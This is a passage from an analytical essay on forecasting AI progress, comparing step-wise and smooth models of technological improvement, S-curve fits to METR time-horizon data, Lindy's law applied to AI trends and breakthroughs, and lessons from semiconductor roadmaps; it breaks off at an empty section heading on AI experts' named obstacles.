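This result is weaker than it seems. Without the extra information, the error was 0.20 for Step And Wait, 0.27 for the logistic curve and 0.45 for the exponential. A forecast of no improvement had an error of 0.24, so much of Step And Wait's advantage over the smooth curves came from predicting that performance would not change. A performance record changes only when somebody sells a better product, while the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied can change every year. Measured by percentage error, Step And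 Wait only tied with the exponential and logistic curves, even with the extra information. Sood and colleagues also point out that their model can approximate a smooth curve with small steps at short intervals.

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for steps in a far larger collection, 1.74 million product records from the electronics distributors DigiKey and Mouser. They define a capability as one numerical property of one kind of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year with at least 40 products, they took the value that only the best 1% beat. The frontier is the best such value so far. An advance is a year in which the frontier improves by more than about 26%, and an episode is an unbroken run of such years.

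The paper found 63 episodes in 29 hand-picked capabilities, and 49 of the episodes (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% for thresholds anywhere from 12% to a doubling. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the improvement, though this figure is high partly because the windows were chosen to start with a large gain.

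Their method also creates some of the steps. Because the frontier can't fall, an unusually good year lifts it and leaves it flat until later products catch up, even if the typical product improves smoothly. A gap in the data can also make several years of progress look like one year's. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge both problems and say that a comparison with smooth progress and with rare random events is still missing.

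For a rough version of the second comparison, suppose large advances happened at random in 22% of years, with no tendency to cluster. A run of advances would then end after one year 78% of the time, which matches the 77.8% that M'Hamdi and Jeong observed. Their figure may therefore show only that large advances are uncommon. In their broader sample of 204 capabilities, such advances occurred in 11% of the years.

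M'Hamdi and Jeong used this broader sample to test whether market conditions help predict an advance. Their baseline model had four inputs from the frontier's history, such as recent improvement and the time since the last advance. A second model added 20 market indicators, which covered competition between manufacturers, the number of products, and the movement of typical products toward the frontier. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models only on earlier years and scored the predictions.

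The additional indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years, as measured by how often a model ranked a capability that advanced higher than one that did not. They also made the larger model overconfident. Where it gave an average chance of 24%, capabilities advanced only 10.7% of the time.

Even the baseline predicted poorly. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.0980, compared with 0.1048 for the larger model. Giving every capability an 11% chance every year would have scored 0.0975, though nobody knew that rate beforehand. The data didn't include prices, sales or the needs of particular customers, so better indicators may exist.

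Together, these studies are decent evidence that the best available performance improves unevenly from year to year, but much weaker evidence that progress comes in layers of successive technologies. A jump in the clock speed of memory chips may come from a new technology or from one good product, and the catalogs don't show which.

### S-curves fitted to METR's data

Ge and colleagues tried to find the layers in AI progress. They used 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single S-curve to the models' 50% time horizons, and its inflection point fell on June 6, 2025. By this fit, AI progress had already begun to slow when they published in February 2026.

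METR had tried an S-curve in its 2025 paper and put the inflection far in the future. Its data then ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain part of the difference from Ge and colleagues' result. How errors are measured also matters. METR fits its trend line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. Doubling GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds makes almost no difference on that scale, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Those models lie near a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a linear scale, which is what the middle of an S-curve looks like.

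They then fitted the layered formula, which treats base capability and reasoning as separate S-curves. They put the formula into METR's equation for the chance of success on a task and chose the constants that made the models' actual successes and failures most probable. The fitted inflection point for base capability is November 21, 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. The fitted inflection point for reasoning is June 6, 2026, half a year after the last model in the data. The layered curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when the layered curve starts to flatten.

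These dates fit a coherent account in which pretraining slowed as larger models became too expensive, and training for reasoning arrived in time to keep the overall trend going. But the fit assumes most of this account. Ge and colleagues decided in advance that there were two layers, that they multiply, and that each one levels off, and used the data only to estimate the dates.

They also tried the layered formula with exponential layers, and with splines, which are curves that can take many shapes. The table gives their mean squared errors. The last column is the square root, which gives the typical error in minutes, the unit of METR's data.

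| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two layers, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two layers, both splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two layers, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that S-curves are more plausible than exponentials within their layered formula. The last row makes this doubtful, because the error for two exponential layers is eight times that of METR's exponential. In a fair comparison it could never be larger, since two exponential layers can reproduce METR's curve exactly if the contribution of reasoning shrinks to almost nothing.

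This is because the curves were fitted to different quantities. Ge and colleagues fitted the layered versions to results on individual tasks but scored them on horizons. They fitted the single S-curve directly to the horizons, which gave it a large advantage in this table, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair and that all the errors come from the same 15 models they used to choose the curves. Testing the curves properly would require results from later models.

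### Testing the fit on later models

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the single S-curve implies a maximum horizon of twice its height there. The inflection falls in early June, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5, whose horizon in METR's original data was 137 minutes. Because the curve rises throughout and fits the points to within a few minutes, its height at the inflection can hardly have been more than 137 minutes. The ceiling should then be no higher than about 274 minutes, or four and a half hours.

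METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in the same month as the paper. But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison needs an adjustment. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. If the ceiling rises in proportion, it becomes about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above this, but its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, so that one result doesn't rule out the curve.

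Claude Mythos Preview greatly strengthens the case against the single S-curve, which was wrong within about two months. METR evaluated the model in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, over twice the curve's adjusted ceiling. METR's measurements are unreliable beyond 16 hours, but the true figure would have to be less than half of that for the curve to hold.

The two-layer version is harder to test because it predicts a later slowdown. Its forecast for July 2026 was still close to METR's exponential, which would have reached very roughly seven hours by then, based on GPT-5's original horizon and a doubling every seven months. A reasoning layer at its inflection can at most double performance from there. If the base layer was also near its ceiling by then, the limit would be about 14 hours, or a little over 20 after the same adjustment for the new tasks. METR reported a horizon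 of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, about twice the adjusted limit. That counts against this version too, though less firmly, because the estimate for Astra comes from yet another set of tasks.

Alexander ranks the paper first in a list of failed attempts to predict when a trend would flatten, and reproduces a chart on which the next model lies far above the fitted curve. Ge and colleagues had said that their goal was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are by offering a competing hypothesis, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also wrote in their abstract that the data do not support exponential growth, even in the short term, and readers could reasonably take that as a prediction. Their point about fragility still holds even though their curve failed, because 15 models were too few to establish either shape.

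The failure doesn't refute the layered model in general, either, because another layer may have arrived in early 2026, perhaps from longer training on complex tasks or from AI systems' own contribution to research. But unless someone names the layer before seeing the results, this explanation could fit any outcome.

### Many small improvements

Some AI researchers think progress seems to come in layers largely because people remember a few famous inventions and forget the hundreds of smaller changes that produced most of the improvement. Their best example is the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations, which changed almost every part of the system, from the network's design to the precision of its arithmetic and the software version.

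If the 21 innovations had been equally effective, each would have made training about 14% faster, a step too small to notice on METR's chart. Companies at the frontier have even more ways to make improvements, since they can also change the training data and the hardware. On this view, progress is steady because it has so many sources.

Defenders of discrete steps reply that small changes improve an existing design but rarely lead to a new kind of design. Engineers did not arrive at the airplane by improving carriages, or at the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT. In AI, these defenders argue that nobody could have reached the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, by gradually adjusting the simple networks of earlier decades.

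The transformer developed fairly gradually. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a network draw on whichever earlier words matter most, and researchers had already used it in machine translation for three years before the transformer was introduced. Other parts came from separate lines of work. The previous leading design, the LSTM, had its own scaling laws. When transformers replaced it, the record for perplexity did not drop suddenly, although it may have started to fall somewhat faster.

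The defenders' better argument is that the best technology for a task often doesn't descend from the previous best. Cars replaced horses, but their inventors started from engines and carriages, not from horse breeding. Someone who studied only the fastest horses would not have foreseen cars. The defenders likewise expect human-level AI to come from a line of research that is now out of favor.

Even so, switching to a new design does not necessarily cause a jump in performance. A new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and buyers switch when it becomes slightly better. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators contaminated ice with ammonia. Some takeovers are faster, such as in machine translation, where neural networks overtook hand-designed systems within a few years, starting in 2014.

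The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things, since performance can improve smoothly while designs change abruptly. The speedrun also doesn't test the layered model's main claim. Training for reasoning may itself consist of hundreds of small improvements, but it counts as a layer because those improvements share a limit and will run out at about the same time. A contest with a fixed target can't show whether that happens, because participants only have to reach the same standard faster.

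### Data that would separate the two models

Measuring the layers separately would give the most direct evidence. METR or the developers could run each new model on the same tasks twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. If Ge and colleagues are right about the base layer, horizons without reasoning should have grown more and more slowly since late 2024. If those horizons have kept doubling at the old rate, their account of the recent past is wrong. The separation would be imperfect, because developers now also train base models on text written by reasoning models.

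Developers could also retrain a recent model with one innovation removed at a time and measure how much performance drops. The results would support the layered model if a few methods accounted for most of the progress, and the speedrun argument if there were many small drops. These runs might be very expensive at the frontier, so researchers would have to use smaller models, which could miss any innovations that matter only at large scale.

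Waiting for the overall trend to bend is easier but slow. At METR's original rate, horizons grow about elevenfold in two years. If the last layer is at its inflection point and no new layer follows, they can at most double. The two forecasts would differ by a factor of five or more after two years. But the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, so a single measurement that imprecise could still fail to distinguish them. If horizons doubled every four months, the gap would widen much sooner.

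Any of these tests would be more informative if forecasters listed the expected layers in advance. For each layer, they would name the method they expect to drive progress next, the tasks where its effect should appear first, and how large an effect would count as a new layer. Without such a list, people who believe in layers can attribute any continued rise to a new one, while those who believe in a steady trend can dismiss any slowdown as noise.

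## When a trend ends and when the next breakthrough comes

The trend model doesn't include when a trend will end, and the layered model needs a date for the next layer, which nobody knows. In May 2026 Scott Alexander proposed using Lindy's law for both problems. Under this rule of thumb, a process that nobody understands should continue for about as long as it has already lasted. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the law to the growth of AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies it to the wait for a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach to building AI.

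### Alexander's two arguments

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but he objects that people who announce the flattening are usually early. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birthrates would level off, and official energy forecasters kept expecting solar installations to level off. The best way to avoid this mistake is to understand the underlying process, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. AI forecasters know what data centers cost, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why scaling laws hold.

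Someone who distrusts the detailed models should therefore treat AI as a black box and fall back on Lindy's law. Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Under Lindy's law, the trend has an even chance of lasting until 2033 and a 22% chance of ending within two years.

In the second argument, Alexander grants for the sake of discussion that large language models will never reach human-level AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a different approach within deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) is needed, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. So the missing idea might be as big as the transformer, or as big as deep learning itself. For an advance as big as the transformer, which Alexander dates to 2017, Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years and a 25%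 chance of one within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a median wait of sixteen more years and a 25% chance of one within about five years.

He expects little delay after that. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers to do that. So even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should take seriously the chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s.

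### Where the percentages come from

The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same rule by thinking about when in a thing's lifetime someone happens to observe it. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and predicted it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

Suppose a process lasts T years in total, and an observer comes across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, or in other words if t/T is no more than t/(t + s). Therefore

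P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

By this formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, which leaves Alexander's 22% chance that it ends. The chance that a trend of age t ends within s years is one quarter when s = t/3, which gives Alexander's three years for the transformer. It is one half when s = t and three quarters when s = 3t. Gott's range for the Wall's remaining life ran from t/3 to 3t, so he gave a 50% chance that it would end within that range.

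Alexander supports the rule with an example of two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers would be surprised if the first erupted within the hour, but not if the second did. The formula puts the chance of an eruption within the hour at about one in 900 million for the first and 86% for the second.

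The same formula gives the transformer's successor a 10% chance of taking more than 81 years. The distribution's tail is so long that the average wait is infinite, although the median is only nine years. Alexander describes the law in terms of both the average and the median, but Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the two versions are incompatible. If the average remaining life equals the present age t, the chance of lasting s more years is the square of t/(t + s). The chance that the AI trend ends within two years then rises from 22% to 40%, and the chance of a transformer-sized breakthrough within three years rises from 25% to 44%. Using the average version would weaken Alexander's first argument and strengthen his second.

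The formula assumes that people ask at a random moment in a trend's life, which is also doubtful for AI. More people hear about a trend as it grows, so someone who asks how long it will last is more likely to be asking late in its life. If the number of people asking grows in proportion to the trend's age, the formula is again squared, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is again 40%.

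### The starting date

Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary start. The table shows what other dates would give.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% |

There is a good case for the last row, because Alexander measures a trend's age from when it last changed shape, and METR's time horizon has been doubling more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole series. If the slope really changed, the trend is two years old by his rule. If the difference is noise around one steady line, the trend should be dated from earlier. Forecasters would therefore have to settle whether the slope changed before applying the rule, even though it is designed for people who know nothing about the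 trend.

A trend can end by speeding up as well as by slowing down, so the 50% in the last row includes the chance of faster progress. A skeptic can't treat it as the chance of a slowdown without some further reason to expect one.

### When age is a poor guide

Gott also tested his method on the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. Ord reports a 94% success rate for 313 world leaders in office on that day in 1993.

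These results are weaker than they look because the intervals are so wide. For the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, the range was about 3 to 4,800 more years. The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that anyone could match this success by giving a similarly wide range without any analysis. It would be better to test the high probabilities that the rule gives to very long lives. Under the rule, Gott at 46 had a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

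Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, a second paper on the subject, locates the error. It's true that half of all processes now under way are in the first half of their lives. But once an observer learns that a process is t years old, the chance that it reaches t + s depends on how many processes of that kind survive to each age:

P(at least s more years) = (share that reach age t + s) / (share that reach age t)

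This equals Gott's formula only if the share of survivors falls in proportion to 1/age. Caves shows that this condition fits a process with no identifiable time scale, and he accepts Gott's formula as the best choice there.

The typical lifespan of dogs is well known. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs from people in his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age, so Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 in total. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

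Gott's reply about random dogs is correct, but it makes the rule much less useful. Ord shows that if someone estimates each year that a creature's remaining life will equal its current age, half the estimates over its lifetime will be too low and half too high, whatever the species. The estimates are too low for puppies and too high for old dogs, and anyone who knows how long dogs live can tell which error to expect.

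AI has some identifiable time scales too. Anthropic's annual revenue grew about 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion in the spring of 2026. Lindy's law would give even odds of three more years at that rate, which would take revenue to $9 trillion, or 8% of the world's present output. Few investors would accept those odds. Spending on computers faces a similar limit. Alexander notes that forecasters who study the inputs think scaling can continue at its current pace for a few more years, and could then accelerate if AI systems speed up research. Those studies are a better basis for a forecast than the age of the trend. His argument works best against someone who rejects every detailed model but is still confident that progress is about to stop.

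### Counting breakthroughs

Applied to breakthroughs, Lindy's law can follow from a simple model of discovery. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate of k per year, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. The chance of none in t years is e^(−kt), and for someone who knows k, the time since the last breakthrough is irrelevant. Ord considers someone who doesn't know k and thinks every value between 0 and some maximum K equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of waiting more than t years is

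(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt). After t years without a breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least s more years is therefore about 1/(K(t + s)) divided by 1/(Kt), or t/(t + s), which is Lindy's law again. It holds here even though the rate never changes, because a long wait is evidence that the rate is low.

So Lindy's law suits a forecaster who has seen one wait and nothing else. Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries contains several waits. It runs from neural networks in the 1950s and multilayer networks in 1967 to deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Since 2010 the gaps have been seven, five and two years, an average of 14/3, or about 4.7. A constant rate of 3/14 per year gives

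1 − e^(−3 × 3/14) = 47%

for a new paradigm within three years, almost double Alexander's 25%. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate hardly changes this. If n breakthroughs have arrived in t years and all rates were equally likely beforehand, the chance of none in the next s years is t/(t + s) raised to the power n + 1. With n = 0 this is Lindy's law. With three breakthroughs in the 16 years since 2010, it gives a 50% chance of another within three years.

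The table compares other ways of reading the same list.

| Method | Chance of a new paradigm within three years |
|---|---|
| Lindy's law, starting from deep learning (2010) | 16% |
| Constant rate, discoveries from 1967 to 2024 | 19% |
| Lindy's law, starting from the transformer (2017) | 25% |
| Constant rate, discoveries from 2010 to 2024 | 47% |
| Lindy's law, starting from step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 60% |

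The estimates differ mostly because they define a breakthrough differently. Alexander's 25% is for an advance as big as the transformer, so he doesn't start counting time again from chatbots or reasoning, whereas the 47% treats both as new paradigms. The 47% fits the view that one more advance on the scale of reasoning would be enough, and a figure near the top of the table fits the view that AI needs another advance as big as deep learning.

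Lists of breakthroughs also tend to include smaller items from recent years. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, which omits the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor. Adding it would raise the rate of breakthroughs in the older period, and the gaps would appear to shrink less quickly.

In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series for 79 years. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while assuming that all 30 teams were equally likely to win each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. One win is little evidence for either number, but the second calculation is better founded because it uses the number of teams and the fact that someone wins almost every year. The long drought mostly reflected bad luck or bad management under people who had since left.

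The second argument has another gap. Lindy's law gives the chance that some breakthrough of the right size arrives, not the chance that it is the one human-level AI requires. If only half of such breakthroughs would be enough for human-level AI, the chance of getting one within three years falls from 25% to about 13%.

### Whether discoveries keep coming

Critics of the first essay reply that no trend can forecast breakthroughs, because they are separate events. They argue that an engineer can learn something about a technology from its S-curve, but not whether anyone will invent a successor. They cite nails, which once accounted for about half a percent of American economic output. A series of inventions cut the cost of nails by over 90%, but then the inventions stopped, and nails have hardly become cheaper since the mid-20th century. Someone applying Lindy's law in 1950 would have expected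 prices to fall for many more decades.

Alexander's defenders answer that a trend built from many S-curves is still a trend, and that nobody has given a reason for discoveries to stop in the next few years. Both points are fair. Past discoveries are some evidence of how often new ones will come, as the constant-rate model assumes, but the critics are right that the rate can drop without any warning in the data. An important difference between nails and AI is that companies had little reason to spend billions on improving nails.

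Later discoveries may also be harder to make, since researchers find the easy ones first. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that fields usually gain researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances about constant. He argues that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and that AI systems will soon add to their work. So he expects breakthroughs to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, and treats the law as an upper bound on the wait.

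But if the time between advances is about constant, the time since the last one shouldn't matter, and Alexander should prefer the constant-rate model to Lindy's law. His reply also assumes that research effort grows at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find. If it grows more slowly, the gaps between advances should lengthen, and Lindy's law could be too optimistic.

### A resumed trend or a jump

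Forecasters disagree about what would happen to the trend if a new paradigm arrived. Alexander expects it to continue almost as before. He thinks companies won't risk much on a new approach while making language models larger keeps improving them. If the improvement stops, he predicts a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have. He then expects progress to resume from where it stopped, at about the old rate. So he thinks extrapolating today's trend may work even if today's models can't reach the milestone being forecast.

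Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a break in the trend instead. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and points to the human cortex, a largely uniform learning system that has produced both farming and rockets. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this also limits them. A system that learned more as the brain does would have to develop its abilities without that help. He compares it to AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a great deal of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond that.

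Byrnes concludes from this that the new approach would look unimpressive until shortly before it overtook everything else. He thinks it would far exceed people at most two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of research, after seeming irrelevant to human-level AI. He expects its training to need a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, perhaps no more than one gaming computer can supply. If he is right, METR's chart would show no sign of the jump in advance.

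Byrnes's estimate of the computation required is the easiest part of his argument to question. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, only a fiftieth of Erdil's estimate for 30 years of activity in a human brain. Critics add that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would take up thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. Byrnes could be right that brains use their connections inefficiently, but the new algorithm would have to be far more efficient than the brain from the start.

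A more general objection is that technologies with great commercial value rarely make sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier. Byrnes concedes this, but offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. The history of AI also mostly supports Alexander. Perplexity did not drop suddenly when the transformer arrived, and several later designs, such as Mamba, have matched the transformer without clearly beating it. Most gains may come from scale, whatever the design. But these designs may also all share a weakness, and Byrnes is proposing something much further from the transformer than any of them.

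Byrnes says a new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. Lindy's law, counting from the transformer, gives that range only a 38% chance, with 36% for earlier and 26% for later. If Byrnes is right about the jump, the trend is little help to a forecaster, because the new paradigm could arrive while the old one is still improving.

### What a surprise teaches

How much a forecast should change after an unexpectedly good result depends on how progress works. Two simple models discussed on the online forum LessWrong lead to different answers.

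In the first, an underlying trend guides progress. Each new system's quality is a random draw from a distribution centered on

G(t) = G₀ × e^(At)

where G₀ is the starting level and A the growth rate. A surprisingly good system was a lucky draw. It may slightly change the estimates of G₀ and A, but otherwise forecasts for later years stay the same. In the second model there is no line to return to. Advances come at random times and multiply quality by random amounts, so a large advance permanently raises the level from which the next ones start. Farmer and Lafond's random walk works in the same way.

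Suppose time horizons double every four months, and a milestone requires a horizon 16 times as long as today's trend value, which is four doublings, or 16 months, away. A company then releases an AI model with twice the expected horizon. If deviations from the trend are temporary, the next release should fall back toward the trend line, and the milestone is still 16 months away. If deviations persist, only three doublings remain, and the expected wait drops to 12 months.

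A third possibility is that researchers draw advances from a limited stock of ideas. The surprise still brings the milestone closer, but it leaves fewer ideas to find, so later progress should be slower. Under this model, a run of breakthroughs can be a reason to expect fewer later, the opposite of what Lindy's law would suggest.

In a preliminary, unpublished analysis, researchers compared the first two models with data on AI and other technologies. Large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterward, which favors independent advances over a return to an underlying trend. However, the researchers had little data, which was probably incomplete, and they ran no rigorous statistical tests. Most of the trends they studied were still growing exponentially, so the result may not apply to a technology close to its limit.

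## Obstacles that experts named in advance

Experts may be able to name the problem the next breakthrough has to solve, even if nobody can predict when it will come. Chip engineers did this for decades, publishing tables that marked the requirements no known method could meet. AI researchers have a less consistent record. Some of the limits they named disappeared within about a year, while others still limit the systems of 2026.

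### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, which seems to rule out forecasts of breakthroughs altogether. His target was historicism, his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

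1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it sets out to provide such a theory.

Few people would dispute the first step. McDonough's example is antibiotics, which changed history in ways nobody foresaw. But a lot can remain predictable even when discoveries have a strong influence. The costs that Farmer and Lafond studied kept falling at fairly steady rates, even as many inventions appeared that nobody had predicted. The third step therefore holds only for events that depend on the details of a discovery.

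Popper thought the second step almost self-evident, because we "cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". That is true of a discovery's content, since anyone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. But people can know other things about a discovery in advance. For example, a government can be confident that its next census will establish the size of the population before it knows the number.

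McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population would outgrow the food supply. Malthus couldn't have known how much farming would improve. He was right that food production had to keep up with the population, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would solve that problem. Popper's argument therefore counts against Malthus's forecast but not his diagnosis. Popper also made an exception for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and "without better farming, people will starve" is one.

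McDonough adds that Marx may have undermined his own forecast by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them. Similarly, an expert who persuades an industry that a technical problem will stop progress gives it a good reason to work on that problem, which may make the warning false.

### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

A bottleneck is the obstacle whose removal would most improve the performance of the whole system. In his 1983 history of electrification, the historian Thomas Hughes called a similar obstacle a reverse salient, a military term for a part of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. strategy+business credits him with first applying the term to technology. *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* (Dedehayir, 2009) distinguishes the two ideas. A factory can keep operating with a bottleneck if its output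 is good enough, but somebody has to correct a reverse salient because it keeps the system from reaching its goal. Institutions can be reverse salients too, as when those that managed music copyright in Japan and Korea held back music on mobile phones.

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, gives an example from the bicycle craze of the 1890s. Manufacturers had begun to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool that worked much faster than the drills they used on the inside. Suppose the tool could finish 20 hubs an hour and the drill only 10. The factory's output would then be

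min(20, 10) = 10 hubs an hour

Doubling the drill's speed would double the output, but speeding up the forming tool further would not increase it. Manufacturers eventually adopted the oil-tube drill, which could run faster without overheating because it carried oil to its cutting edge.

Rosenberg used such cases to explain why engineers work on one problem rather than another. Every firm wants lower costs, but that wish is too general to guide research. An imbalance between two machines, a strike or an accident gives engineers a more specific problem to work on, and Rosenberg calls these focusing devices. In 1825, for example, Manchester cotton manufacturers whose skilled spinners had gone on strike asked for help from the inventor Richard Roberts, who invented a spinning machine that did much of the spinners' work.

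Engineers who find a bottleneck may solve it within the existing system, as the bicycle makers did. Thomas Edison couldn't do this with his direct-current system, which could supply electricity efficiently only within a couple of kilometers of a generator, according to *Reverse Salients*. He tried a third wire and storage batteries, which helped but didn't solve the problem, and alternating current then replaced the whole system. Armorers never solved the problem of weight. By 1588 a suit that gave real protection against firearms could weigh over 100 pounds even without the leg pieces, and by the mid-17th century most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jacket.

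The size of a problem is also a poor guide to how widely useful its solution will be. Henry Bessemer wanted a metal strong enough for a new gun he had designed, and his search led to a process for making steel that was useful far beyond artillery.

### The semiconductor roadmaps

The chip industry wrote down its unsolved problems more systematically than almost any other industry. In 1992 the American Semiconductor Industry Association coordinated a roadmap that looked 15 years ahead. Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined the project, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

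The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001) listed the technical values the industry would have to reach each year to stay on Moore's law. It colored a value red where "manufacturable solutions are not known", and engineers called the band of red cells the Red Brick Wall. By 2001, most of the red areas began within five years. The roadmap warned that some readers made the serious mistake of treating every number as certain to come true, whatever its color.

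The semiconductor industry's early targets, reproduced in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), put features of 100 nanometers in 2007. In 1999 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) warned that an obstacle at that size could block further progress by 2005, and two years later it moved the date up to 2003. The obstacle did not stop the industry, which was selling chips with smaller features by 2004, three years before the early target for 100 nanometers.

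One of the problems behind the wall was leakage through the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon below. Engineers had thinned this layer as they shrank the transistor, and once it was only a few atoms thick, electrons began to tunnel through it. The gate's control over the current depends on its capacitance,

C = κε₀A/d

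where A is the gate's area, d the thickness of the layer, ε₀ a physical constant and κ a property of the insulating material. The traditional material, silicon dioxide, has a κ of about 4. A material with a κ of 20 gives the same capacitance with a layer five times as thick, and far fewer electrons can tunnel through that.

Researchers began looking for such materials in the mid-1990s. In 2001 ITRS judged that low-power chips might need one by about 2005, and Intel launched its first chips with one in 2007. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, concludes that the problem was very easy to foresee, but that finding a workable solution took a lot of tinkering with unpredictable results. Still, the engineers had identified the problem and the kind of solution in advance, and their date was only about two years too early.

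They did much worse on clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues had described how smaller transistors could run faster at lower voltages without raising a chip's power use for its size. As an exception, they noted that a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and that this leakage doesn't shrink as designers would like. The leakage eventually kept chipmakers from lowering the voltage much further, so faster chips became hotter. The 1995 and 2003 editions of a leading textbook both described power as a growing concern, with no new technology in sight to relieve it.

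Yet in 2005 ITRS still expected clock speeds to rise by about 17% a year through 2022. It did not account for the limit on power until 2007, when it cut the expected growth rate to about 8%. Starting from its 2007 figure of 4.7 gigahertz, clock speeds would reach about 51 gigahertz in 2022 at the old rate and about 15 at the new one. The fastest desktop processors sold in 2022 ran at just under 6 gigahertz. Chipmakers had got around the limit by putting several processors on each chip.

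So the engineers had known about the obstacle for three decades, yet their projections still assumed that somebody would remove it. ITRS may have meant its numbers as targets, to show what the industry needed. The LessWrong commentator asked industry insiders which explanation was right. Dennard answered that he couldn't separate wishful thinking from hard facts, and added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

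### What 25 AI experts named

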